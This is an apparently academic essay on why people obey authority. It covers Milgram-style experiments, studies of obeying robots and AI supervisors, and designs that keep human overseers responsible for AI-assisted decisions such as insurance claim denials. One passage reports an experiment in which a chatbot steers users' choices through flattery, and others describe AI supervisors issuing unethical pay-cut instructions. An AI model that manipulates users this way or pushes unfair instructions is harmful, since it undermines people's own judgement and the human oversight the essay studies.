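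Trust may also lead people to obey by making them underestimate the danger, an explanation that neither side emphasises. A participant who believes that a Yale researcher would never let a man die thinks that the shocks are less dangerous than they sound. She has the facts wrong, much like the drone pilots who overrated their robot, but she has not handed over responsibility or decided that science is worth a death. In the rule, her trust raises p, the probability that going on is right, and so lowers the harm she expects.

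### Tests with real shocks

Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, avoided the problem of disbelief by using real shocks. She recruited 180 volunteers in pairs. In each of 96 rounds, one partner saw the other's hand on a screen and heard an order to give or withhold a shock, and 64 of the orders were to give one. The shocks were mildly painful, at a level the recipient had accepted beforehand. The partners swapped roles halfway through.

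In some versions of the experiment, participants could choose freely in a separate set of rounds. They gave shocks in 32 per cent of the free rounds and 68 per cent of the rounds under orders. The orders roughly doubled the rate of shocks, even though Caspar threatened nobody and participants could press the other button.

Identifying with the experimenter made no difference to how often people refused. The data were about eight times as likely if the two were unrelated as if they were related. Identifying with the victim had no clear effect either. But half of the versions of the study gave participants a reason to obey, by telling them that it was checking measurements of brain activity linked to movement. People refused 20 per cent of the orders to shock when given this reason and 43 per cent when not.

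The second result seems to support engaged followership, because a scientific purpose cut refusals by more than half. The two findings are compatible if people care about the purpose and not the experimenter. Caspar's questionnaire asked about ties to the experimenter, with items like "I feel strong ties with this experimenter". Grzyb and Dolinski argue that Haslam and Reicher wrongly combine identifying with science and identifying with a scientist. If they are right, Caspar's results count only against the part of the theory about identifying with the scientist.

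Le and Caspar repeated the test with a more diverse group. They reasoned that if the agentic state theory is right, people who identify strongly with the experimenter might hand over responsibility more easily and feel less of it. Under engaged followership, these people should feel more responsible, because they have adopted the experimenter's goals. Participants who identified more with the experimenter did not differ from the others in how responsible they felt or how often they refused.

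However, the researchers split participants at the median identification score, and the "low" identification group still averaged 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7. Most people in that group identified with the experimenter at least moderately. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who dislike or distrust the person giving the orders, as a claims reviewer may distrust her manager.

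Caspar and Pech write that studies of real behaviour have found no reliable support for engaged followership. In one 2022 study, people who identified more with the experimenter did obey more, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. In all these experiments, participants gave mild shocks to people who had agreed to receive them, so identification might matter more when obeying is harder to justify.

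Felt responsibility was a better predictor of refusal. In the 2021 experiment, people who felt more responsible refused more often, and Le and Caspar found a similar but weaker link. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook, cites a 2011 study by Jerry Burger and colleagues that also connects responsibility with refusal. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who refused often may have felt more responsible because they had made more decisions of their own.

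### The difficulty of saying no

Grzyb and Dolinski also describe an explanation from Nestar Russell and Raphaël Künstler, who think that many of Milgram's participants wanted to stop but dreaded a confrontation with the experimenter. Milgram also wrote that participants feared seeming arrogant or rude. This explanation doesn't require participants to lose their sense of responsibility or believe in a cause. Künstler sorted the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether participants had to start an open clash to stop. On average, 55 per cent of participants went to the end in versions where stopping required a clash, compared with 11 per cent in the others.

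This difference is large, but Künstler sorted the versions after their results were known, and the versions also differed in other ways. In the version where the experimenter left the room, for example, participants no longer had to refuse him to his face. They were also less supervised, had less contact with the scientist they might have identified with, and had nobody present to reassure them that the learner was safe. The lower obedience in that version is therefore consistent with every explanation.

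Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 experiment tried to change how responsible participants felt. They argued that Milgram's "teacher" was an examiner, who only tested the learner and punished his mistakes. In their version, 40 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables before testing him, and 40 only tested him. They expected people who had taught him to feel partly responsible for his errors and so be less willing to punish him.

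Nine of the teachers and four of the examiners refused to go to 150 volts, where the procedure ended. This difference was not statistically significant, and in the researchers' Bayesian analysis the refusals were about seven times as probable if teaching had no effect as if it had one. However, the experimenter had to prod the teachers significantly more often than the examiners. Teaching someone may therefore make people more reluctant to hurt him without leading many of them to stop.

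The study doesn't show that the teachers felt more responsible, because nobody asked them. They may have come to like the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski admit that engaged followership could explain either outcome, since teaching might strengthen a person's tie to the research or to the learner. They prefer to describe participants as caught between two things they want to avoid, hurting the learner and disappointing the experimenter.

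Götz and colleagues reached a similar view from their video recordings. Most people who killed the beetles seemed to feel obliged to do as the experimenter said, and few showed enthusiasm for his goal. The prod about the purpose of the research persuaded only a few. Götz and colleagues suggest that people who begin a joint task feel they owe it to their partner to finish, particularly when the partner is in charge.

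### What the obedient person has in mind

The explanations can be put side by side as thoughts that one of Milgram's participants might have had at 300 volts.

| Explanation | What the participant thinks | Effect in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | "I'm only doing what he tells me, so this is his responsibility." | Lowers r |
| Engaged followership | "This is horrible, but the research is worth it." | Raises B |
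| Trust in the experimenter | "He would stop if the man were in real danger." | Raises p |
| Fear of confrontation | "I want to stop, but I can't say so to his face." | Raises B |

The last two rows may apply differently to operators. A claims reviewer can override a denial without facing anyone, so fear of confrontation should affect her less, unless she later has to defend the override to her manager. But she may well trust an appeals office to catch any serious mistake, just as Milgram's participants trusted the experimenter.

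People in the same experiment can obey for different reasons. Caspar asked the people who had not deliberately disobeyed her why they had complied, and an independent judge sorted the answers of 70 of them. Thirty-one said they had done it for science, and 31 referred to respect for authority, including one who thought it was normal to follow an order. Seventeen said the shocks were tolerable. Some gave more than one reason.

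## Obedience when the instruction comes from a machine

Some of the reasons people have for obeying a person may be missing when the instruction comes from a machine. Milgram's participants could ask the experimenter whether the learner was all right, and many of them dreaded offending him. The claims reviewer who sees "deny" on her screen can't ask the program questions or offend it.

### What each explanation predicts

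The four explanations of obedience disagree about when an operator will comply and how she will feel about it.

| Explanation | Operators comply more when | How they feel about the act |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | The machine seems to have authority over them | Less responsible |
| Engaged followership | They are committed to the organisation and its mission | Responsible, and perhaps proud |
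| Trust in a supervisor's care | They believe that someone has checked the system | Untroubled, because they expect little harm |
| Fear of confrontation | A person will notice a refusal and mind it | Uneasy |

The first row is hard to apply to machines because Milgram described a person who carries out someone else's wishes, and a reviewer may well think that software has no wishes. She could still see herself as an instrument of the managers who bought the software, in which case the machine only passes on their authority.

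Engaged followership also predicts what operators do without instructions. Haslam and Reicher argue that organisations succeed only if their followers can depart from a script. A reviewer who believes in cutting costs would therefore look for savings in files that the model has not marked, whereas one in an agentic state would only follow the instructions on the screen.

The third explanation is that a reviewer assumes the insurer's doctors, or a regulator, would never allow a dangerous model to be used. This differs from overtrust because the reviewer may have no opinion of the model's accuracy.

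### Shocks on a robot's orders

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), 40 participants tested a "learner" in the next room and pressed a higher switch on a shock generator after each mistake. A humanoid robot gave the instructions to 20 of them and a professor to the other 20. For ethical reasons, the procedure stopped at the tenth switch, or 150 volts.

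Of the 20 people instructed by a professor, 18 pressed all ten switches, as did 18 of the 20 instructed by a robot. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

This is good evidence that many people will give what they think are painful shocks on a robot's orders, but poor evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor. Two people refused in the professor's group. Even if eight of the 20 people with the robot had refused, lowering obedience to 60 per cent, the difference would not have been significant by the usual test (Fisher's exact test).

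The same procedure produces about 90 per cent obedience with a human experimenter, as it did among the 40 examiners Grzyb and Dolinski tested. It also stops early, at the voltage at which Milgram's participants were most likely to refuse, so it can't show whether a robot could get people to continue past that point.

Participants could also easily guess that people at the university had programmed the robot and arranged the session. They may have been obeying those people, or trusting them not to let a robot injure anyone. Science in Poland mentions research on evacuating a burning building in which most people followed a robot's directions to a dark room with no visible exit. They presumably thought the robot knew the way, or that nobody would have put it in charge otherwise. They are very unlikely to have followed it because they felt they had to obey.

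### Dull work under a robot

In experiments on tedious work, people have usually obeyed robots less than they obeyed other people. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, asked participants to change the extensions of computer files one by one. A supervisor urged them to continue if they paused for more than ten seconds. When the supervisor was a person, 75 per cent of participants obeyed, compared with 63 per cent when it was the humanoid robot Pepper.

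People also worked less hard for the robot. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that participants changed an average of 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot. The average time per file was 23 seconds under the human and 82 under the robot. People who took more than three times as long per file should have finished far fewer than 224 files, so a few very slow participants probably raised the average time under the robot.

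Earlier experiments with the same task found a wider gap. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* describes one in which a small, childlike robot got 46 per cent of participants to keep renaming files for 80 minutes, even after they had said they wanted to quit. A human experimenter got 86 per cent to continue. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, about half the participants continued for a robot, and the researchers found no effect of the robot's form. One of their robots looked like a computer server, which is closer to the reviewer's system than a humanoid is.

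Even people with military training seem to obey robots less than humans. Haring and colleagues had cadets search blurry radar images for hostile targets while a coach urged them on. The cadets kept going for about 28 minutes with a human coach and for roughly 8 to 11 minutes with robot coaches.

These tasks were boring but harmless, so participants had no victim to worry about and no guilt to shift onto whoever gave the orders. The results show that people obey a machine less readily than a person, but several explanations fit. Participants may have seen the robot as a lesser authority, cared less about its project, or felt less embarrassed about slacking in front of it. The drop in speed points towards embarrassment, because someone who was merely following orders could work just as fast for a robot.

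### Instructions to be unfair and to be generous

Office decisions are closer to the reviewer's work. In four experiments with a total of 1,701 participants, researchers compared unethical instructions from an AI supervisor and a human one. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie, a single parent with a two-year-old. After they named a figure, their supervisor told them that single parents miss more work and that the cut should be $4,151. The supervisor was either an experienced personnel specialist or an AI program, and either one controlled the participant's promotion and pay rises. A separate group rated the instruction 2.1 on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

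The researchers measured how far people moved towards the instruction:

adherence = (final figure − first figure) / (instructed figure − first figure)

Adherence scores run from 0, for someone who ignores the supervisor, to 1, for someone who adopts the supervisor's figure. The average was 0.31 with the human supervisor and 0.24 with the AI, so people resisted the AI more but still moved about a quarter of the way to its figure. At those averages, a participant who had first suggested cutting $1,000 would end up cutting about $1,977 with the human and $1,756 with the AI.

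Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, used the same measure in six experiments with 1,642 people, but the supervisors in these experiments recommended good deeds. In one scenario, participants said how many weekend hours they would volunteer for environmental work, and the supervisor then recommended 416 hours a year. In another, they planned how far to walk in a week when their company donated to charity for every thousand steps.

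| Instruction or advice | Adherence to a person | Adherence to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a single parent's pay | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Cut a single parent's bonus | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Volunteer 416 hours a year | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walk 98,000 steps for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The second row comes from the last of the four pay experiments, in which 320 participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus, though everyone actually received the full amount. The volunteering result is weak because the difference was only just significant, and was no longer significant once Xu and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI.

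An AI supervisor seems to have less influence than a human one, whether it tells people to do something wrong or gives them good advice. The first two rows alone could mean that people's consciences are more alert when a machine asks them to do wrong. The last two rows make this explanation unlikely, because people also followed a machine's good advice less than a person's. However, the rows come from different samples and tasks, and nobody has given the same participants both good and bad instructions.

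The two teams explain the gap differently. In the pay experiments, the researchers attribute it partly to perceived mind, meaning how capable people believe a supervisor is of planning and feeling. People who saw more of a mind in their supervisor complied more. But when the researchers described the AI as powerful and able to experience emotions, participants saw more of a mind in it and did not comply more. In another experiment, a human supervisor described as short on empathy and poor at planning had no more influence than an AI, though this may only mean that people give less weight to instructions from a bad supervisor.

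The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have assumed a human manager knew something about Jamie that justified the cut. If so, they followed the human further because they trusted him to have a reason.

Xu and colleagues point to evaluation apprehension, which is worry about what someone will think of you. Participants rated statements such as that the supervisor would look down on them if they performed poorly, and their ratings showed less worry when the supervisor was an AI. This worry is similar to the fear of confrontation that may have kept some of Milgram's participants giving shocks, and its absence is consistent with how slowly people worked under Pepper. People followed an AI supervisor's advice more when the supervisor was more humanlike, perhaps because they could more easily imagine it disapproving of them.

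In an exploratory analysis of the first pay experiment, people who said they usually obey their superiors without question showed a larger gap in obedience between the human and the AI than other participants did. Their habit of obedience seems to be specific to people. If authority itself put people into an agentic state, they should have been among the most ready to obey a machine with the same formal powers.

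### A rule from ChatGPT

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports a larger experiment that found no gap. Its 977 American participants saw a screen with 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin vanished every second, and participants could press "Stop" at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one.

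Of the participants who learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3 per cent obeyed it, compared with 63.9 per cent of those who learned that a fellow user of the recruitment website had chosen it. Each group had about 490 people, which allowed the researchers to rule out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points.

Participants felt closer to the human stranger than to ChatGPT, with average ratings of 5.7 and 3.9 on an 11-point scale. If people obeyed because they identified with whoever made the rule, fewer should have followed ChatGPT's rule. Within each group, those who felt closer to the rule's author obeyed four or five percentage points more often, but the difference was not significant. Trust in the author didn't explain compliance either.

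People's beliefs about the rule mattered more. They followed it more often if they thought that people should generally follow rules and if they expected others to follow this one. Suri and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if different shares of other people disapproved of rule-breaking. If hardly anyone disapproved, 44 per cent of each group said they would obey. If nearly everyone disapproved, 74 per cent said they would obey ChatGPT's rule and 80 per cent said they would obey the human's.

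A reviewer may accept the model's recommendations because accepting them is the procedure and she assumes the other reviewers do the same. She can do this without respecting the machine, believing in the insurer or trusting that anyone has tested the software. None of the four explanations in the first table covers this case.

The experiment differs from an insurer's office in two ways. Participants who obeyed gave up their own money, and the researchers' instructions presented the rule no matter who or what had chosen it, so some participants may have thought the researchers wanted them to follow it.

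### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because each team compared the machine with a different kind of person. Suri compared ChatGPT with an anonymous stranger without rank, who was easy to match. In the office experiments, the human was a boss whose good opinion mattered, and people obeyed the AI less. The professor in the shock experiment should have been at least as hard to match as the boss. The robot apparently matched him, but with 20 people in each group, Grzyb and colleagues would probably have missed a 12-point gap like the one in the file task.

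Another difference is who is physically present. Dolinski tested 160 people in four versions of the shock procedure and found that they obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was. A robot's presence may also increase obedience. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people were more willing to carry out an odd request, such as throwing a book into the bin, when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on video. The reviewer has neither the machine nor the patient in front of her. Going by Dolinski's result, the machine's absence should make her less likely to obey, and the patient's absence should make her more likely to.

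The tasks also affected participants differently. Renaming files takes up the participant's time, and refusing lets them go home, whereas a participant who obeys an order to shock somebody loses only peace of mind. The file task is therefore a poor basis for predicting that 63 per cent of operators would carry out a harmful order from a machine, since people may put up with an hour of boredom for reasons that would not persuade them to hurt anyone.

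Obedience also depends on whether the machine gives orders on its own authority or passes on an institution's. Haslam and colleagues found that Milgram's participants obeyed more when the experimenter was legitimate and consistent. A computer system is usually consistent, but its legitimacy comes from whoever installed it. *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, from the University of Toronto, describes an experiment in which 32 volunteers did memory tasks with help from the robot Pepper. Pepper persuaded them to change their answers more often when a human ran the session and the robot acted as a peer than when the robot was in charge. The study is small, and its tasks had nothing to do with harm, but it suggests that an insurer would lose little compliance by calling its model's output a "recommendation" rather than an order.

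The theory of the agentic state also predicts that people hand over responsibility, which obedience rates can't show. Salatino's cadets felt less responsible with a computer's support than without it. But Nyilasy and colleagues' bank scenarios suggest that people keep more responsibility when they work with an AI than with a colleague. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 observers judged people who had followed selfish advice, and shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. If responsibility is harder to pass to a machine, the theory predicts that people will obey machines less than they obey other people. Most of these experiments found that, but fear of disapproval also predicts it.

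Engaged followership and trust in a supervisor's care have not been properly tested with machines, because none of these experiments varied the institution behind the machine or told only some participants that someone had checked it. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment in which Grzyb, Doliński and others presented Milgram's task as either science or marketing. They found no significant effect, but a person gave the orders in that experiment.

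### The missing experiment

To separate the explanations, an experiment has to change one reason for obeying at a time. Participants could act as reviewers who decide whether other people keep a small payment for work they did. An AI system would recommend withholding some payments, including several where the file plainly shows that the person did the work. The harm would be real but slight, and the people affected would have agreed beforehand to risk the money. All reviewers would see the same record of the system's accuracy, so that differences in overtrust would not distort the result.

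The researchers would then vary four things independently.

| What varies | First version | Second version | Explanation that predicts more compliance in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The system advises | The system has the formal power to instruct | Agentic state |
| Mission | Savings go to a company's owners | Savings go to a charity the reviewer supports | Engaged followership |
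| Checking | Nobody has tested the system for harm | An independent team has tested it and approved its use | Trust in a supervisor's care |
| Visibility | Nobody learns who refused | A manager reads each refusal and discusses it with the reviewer | Fear of confrontation |

Half of the reviewers would receive the same recommendations from a person. After each decision, but before learning its effects, reviewers would rate how responsible and proud they felt and how much harm they expected. Some files would carry no recommendation. Committed followers would be expected to withhold payments on those files too, unlike people who were only following instructions.

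The mission would be the hardest part to get right. A label alone may not create commitment, since calling the research neuroscience did not reliably make Birney and colleagues' participants continue for longer. The researchers should measure support for the charity weeks before the experiment, and also recruit people who think it does good but feel no attachment to it. If reviewers with and without this attachment complied equally, the benefit would explain their compliance better than identification with the charity.

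The experiment would need many more people than the robot study had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 63 versus 75 per cent, it would need about 230 people on each side of a comparison. Each factor divides the whole sample in half, so 460 participants would be enough to test all four. Testing whether a factor has a larger effect with a machine than with a person would take about four times as many, if the two effects also differ by 12 points. Suri's experiment had 977 participants, so this would be expensive but feasible.

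If reviewers' compliance depended only on whether a manager would see their refusals, the machine would hardly matter, and reviewers who seemed to be obeying it would be obeying the manager.

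## Designing the decision so that operators stay responsible

An insurer can change the reviewer's screen without first working out why she follows the AI's recommendations. For example, it could hide the recommendation until she has read the file, or describe the patient in a full sentence. Researchers have tested several such changes, but mostly on tasks where mistakes harm nobody.

### What an operator needs

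Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for overseeing a system effectively. A person has causal power if she can change the outcome, and epistemic access if she knows enough to see the risk and how to avert it. She has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent. She has fitting intentions if she wants to prevent the harm. They argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

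The claims reviewer has causal power if her overrides take effect. She has poor epistemic access because the summary on her screen leaves out the stairs at the patient's home and she has forty more files waiting. If she is paid by the number of files she clears, her intentions are probably divided too.

A reviewer's feeling of responsibility is separate from these conditions. She can feel responsible for something she couldn't have prevented, or feel nothing about a denial she could easily have stopped. Designers have to attend to both the feeling and her actual control over the decision, because Bandura's mechanisms act on the feeling, while the patient depends on her being able to stop a wrong denial.

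| Change to the decision | What it should counter | Main tests | Harm to others in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a meaningful choice | Displacement of responsibility | Delivery-drone crashes | None |
| Decide before seeing the advice | Overtrust | Choosing ingredients, reading product reviews | None |
| Write down a reason | Displacement, overtrust | Planning a trip and a presentation | None |
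| Describe the people and the harm plainly | Dehumanisation, euphemism, ignored consequences | Older shock experiments without AI | Apparent shocks |
| Show competing values together | One-sided moral justification | No direct test | – |
| Give explicit instructions | Displacement by those who set the goal | Die rolls, a tax task, a computer game | Slight, to a charity |
| Allow enough time | Overtrust, displacement | Military decisions, luggage screening | Simulated deaths and damage |

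### Fewer options and better decisions

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, overseers who could select only one action decided faster and more accurately than the others, but felt less responsible for the final crash. Preventing crashes and making overseers feel responsible would therefore require different screens.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in the same experiment who had only one available action felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and that both differences grew over the ten rounds. Participants' motivation did not measurably fall. The session took about 40 minutes, so the effect on someone who does this for years could be much larger. Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, but success may have made them feel autonomous, because they learned after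 each round whether they had saved the drone.

Employees who are given no say in a decision may also find other ways to influence it. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose job was to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decision. Some began to manipulate the details to get the decision they wanted, which made their influence harder to check than if they had been allowed to choose openly.

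The gain in accuracy depends on how good the system is. The simulated AI in the drone experiment never removed the correct action in the first nine rounds, which no real system can guarantee. Sterz and colleagues describe a more careful method, in which the system offers a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts alone; otherwise a person chooses from it. People have done better on some tasks when limited to such a set. If the chosen probability is 95 per cent, though, the set may leave out the correct answer, and so prevent anyone from choosing it, in up to one case in twenty.

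A short calculation helps to decide whether an override is worth keeping. Let q be the share of the model's denials that are right, d the share of wrong denials that a reviewer overrides, and f the share of right denials that she overrides by mistake. Her overrides increase the number of correct decisions if

(1 − q)d > qf

If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, her overrides help only if she overrides wrong denials at more than nine times the rate of right ones. A reviewer who overrides 5 per cent of the right denials must therefore override more than 45 per cent of the wrong ones. With a perfect model (q = 1), her overrides can only make things worse, as was the case for the overseers in the first nine rounds.

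This treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose a wrong denial does 100 units of harm and an unnecessary stay in the clinic does 10. The condition then becomes 100(1 − q)d > 10qf, or d > 0.9f when q is 0.9. Even a reviewer who overrode denials at random would do slightly more good than harm, which suggests that the model denies too often. Removing the reviewer's override because it lowers the accuracy rate would be a mistake.

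Giving the operator only one option is justified only when the system is very accurate and its errors are no worse than the operator's. In that case, it is hard to see why anyone should have to press the button. Faas and colleagues themselves ask whether an organisation should require human oversight that adds nothing and leaves the overseer feeling less responsible. For a parcel drone, it may be better to let the system act and hold its owner accountable, but few people would accept that for a strike on a house.

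Dull or meaningless work also affects the fourth condition, fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about oversight jobs, concedes that designers can't stop an overseer with bad intentions, but argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

### Choices that change nothing

The overseers with several options felt responsible for a crash that none of those options would have prevented. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options. Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. The reviewer's override is real but unattractive, since it works but takes up her time. It would become a pseudo-option if a supervisor routinely restored the denials she had overridden.

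Giving operators a token choice can be worse than giving them none, because they take the blame while everyone else believes somebody is checking. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* of an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility but lack the means to prevent harm.

Asking operators how responsible they feel can't expose this problem, since the drone overseers would have said they felt responsible. The organisation has to check the final outcome of each decision. Suppose reviewers override 40 of 100 wrong denials and a supervisor reinstates 36 of those denials. The override rate of 40 per cent looks healthy, but only four patients keep their care, so the insurer should report that figure.

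A choice can be empty in a less obvious way if the system has already shaped what the operator notices. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a person may keep formal authority while the system redirects her attention and confidence. The paper focuses more on the person affected by the decision, and on whether he has room to understand and question it. If anyone had asked the man with the broken hip before the reviewer clicked, he could have told the insurer about his stairs.

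### Deciding before seeing the advice

An operator who sees the recommendation first tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then reads the defendant's file with that score in mind. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they read the summary before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion at all.

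A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they accept advice. In the best-known experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

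| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overtrust, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall results. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 67 per cent with forcing, which cancelled most of the gain from following bad advice less often. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing makes people rely less on correct predictions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding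 first to a simple delay.

These designs have other drawbacks. Waiting 30 seconds per file would add 20 minutes to the reviewer's forty files. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, although they didn't find the task harder or trust the AI significantly less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, reports that in earlier research, people often found the designs that reduced overtrust most frustrating or cumbersome to use. Staff who dislike a step will probably look for ways to avoid it.

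Newer experiments have not found a clearly better version. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of the AI's explanation so that they would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overtrust compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces and found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow it less when it was wrong. People shown its past performance still tended to follow its mistakes.

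All these tasks measure accuracy. In the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, where participants thought about killing civilians, everyone identified the target before the robot spoke, yet they still deferred to it in most disagreements. Committing to an answer first clearly didn't prevent this, though they might have deferred even more often if the robot had spoken first. They had only a brief memory to weigh against the robot's answer. A reviewer who decides first would need to see the full file for her first judgment to be worth defending.

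### Who checks whom

In *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) propose that in security work a person should decide and the AI should object only if it detects a clear mistake or signs of stress. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the AI decides and a person may veto it.

Their example is a drone carrying a bomb towards a stadium. A defence system can bring it down, but people will die wherever it falls. In the usual arrangement, the AI chooses a park because the population there is low, and the operator, who is in a hurry, lets the choice stand, but a kindergarten is holding its garden party there. In the alternative, the AI shows the possible crash sites without recommending one. The operator checks who is in the park and chooses another site, where more people will probably die. The AI objects, but the operator makes the final decision.

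Christen and colleagues argue that the operator is then clearly responsible. That is plausible, but clear responsibility doesn't guarantee a better outcome. In their own example, the operator spares the children but sacrifices a larger number of other people. Neither arrangement settles whether that choice is morally right.

They also give a practical reason for the reversal. In one of their experiments, people watched the beginning of recorded moon landings in a computer game and predicted whether each would succeed. They were right 68 per cent of the time when a human expert was flying and 58 per cent when an AI was, and didn't realise that they were worse at judging the AI. People who can't tell when a machine is about to fail can't supervise it well. But the reversal requires machines to be better at predicting human mistakes, which the experiment didn't test. And if an AI objected too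 often, a tired operator would accept its objections like any other recommendation.

### Writing down a reason

Having to write a reason for a decision is supposed to make the operator think and remind her that someone may ask her to defend it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested the first purpose with 150 people, who planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them by methods such as flattery. Without protection, they followed 71.7 per cent of the steered recommendations. A brief warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7 per cent. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of the others.

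With 30 people in each group, the study is too small to show that requiring people to write does harm, but it offers no support for adding that requirement. The study suggests that people who have to write may talk themselves into the choice they were about to make, though it didn't test that explanation. It also cites earlier work in which forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions.

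In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, the overseers also had to explain every decision in writing. Those with only one available action still felt less responsible, so writing did not make up for the missing choice. But all the overseers had to write explanations, and doing so may have raised everyone's sense of responsibility somewhat.

Which decision requires a reason can affect what operators choose. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated workplace for psychologists who diagnose patients with an AI, lets them confirm the AI's prediction with one click but requires a short statement to override it. The designers wanted to discourage impulsive changes, but this arrangement, which the claims reviewer also has, discourages considered changes too. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after an override may let a bad recommendation stand if they think they can't explain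 their doubts well.

Under the rule B > r(1 − p)H, an equal requirement could change what reviewers decide. Suppose that 7 of the 10 units in B come from avoiding the written justification. If the reviewer must write one whichever way she decides, B falls to 3. The trusting and the detached reviewer in the first example both had a felt cost of 4, so both would now refuse, although neither has changed her mind about the model or her responsibility. Reviewers would have to write more on every file. But if the insurer required a reason only for denials, some reviewers would approve unnecessary stays to avoid writing one.

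The question the reviewer is asked also matters. She can answer "Why do you agree?" by copying the line about expected length of stay, but she would have to check the file to answer "Can the patient climb the stairs at home?"

### Showing the people and the harm

Plain descriptions should counter euphemism, dehumanisation and the neglect of consequences. The reviewer's screen might replace "deny" and a confidence score with "He is 78, lives alone and can't yet climb stairs. If you approve this denial, he goes home on Friday." This accurate description raises H, the harm she perceives.

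The support for showing operators who a decision will affect comes from experiments without AI. In Bandura's experiment, supervisors gave mild shocks when they had heard a humanising description of the problem solvers, and Milgram's participants obeyed less when the learner was closer to them. A count of the people affected is a poor substitute for a description. In Christen and colleagues' example of a park, the count was accurate but left out that the people were children.

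The screen should also state how often the system fails. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting, telling people how often the AI was wrong by giving either its accuracy or its risk of error. Emphasising the risk of error did more to protect people's decisions from the AI's bias. "Wrong for one patient in ten" is therefore probably a better label than "90 per cent accurate".

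Reviewers who read forty vivid descriptions a day may suffer or grow numb. Bandura thought that much of the drone crews' stress came from seeing their victims in close-up. Vivid descriptions also bias reviewers towards the people described. The reviewer would read about the man on the stairs but not about the members whose premiums pay for his stay.

Moral justification is easiest when people see only one good, such as lower premiums or military advantage. Showing competing values together is meant to make it harder. A fair insurance screen would show the likely harm to the patient beside the cost of the extra weeks of care, and a targeting screen would show the civilians at risk from a strike beside the soldiers at risk without one.

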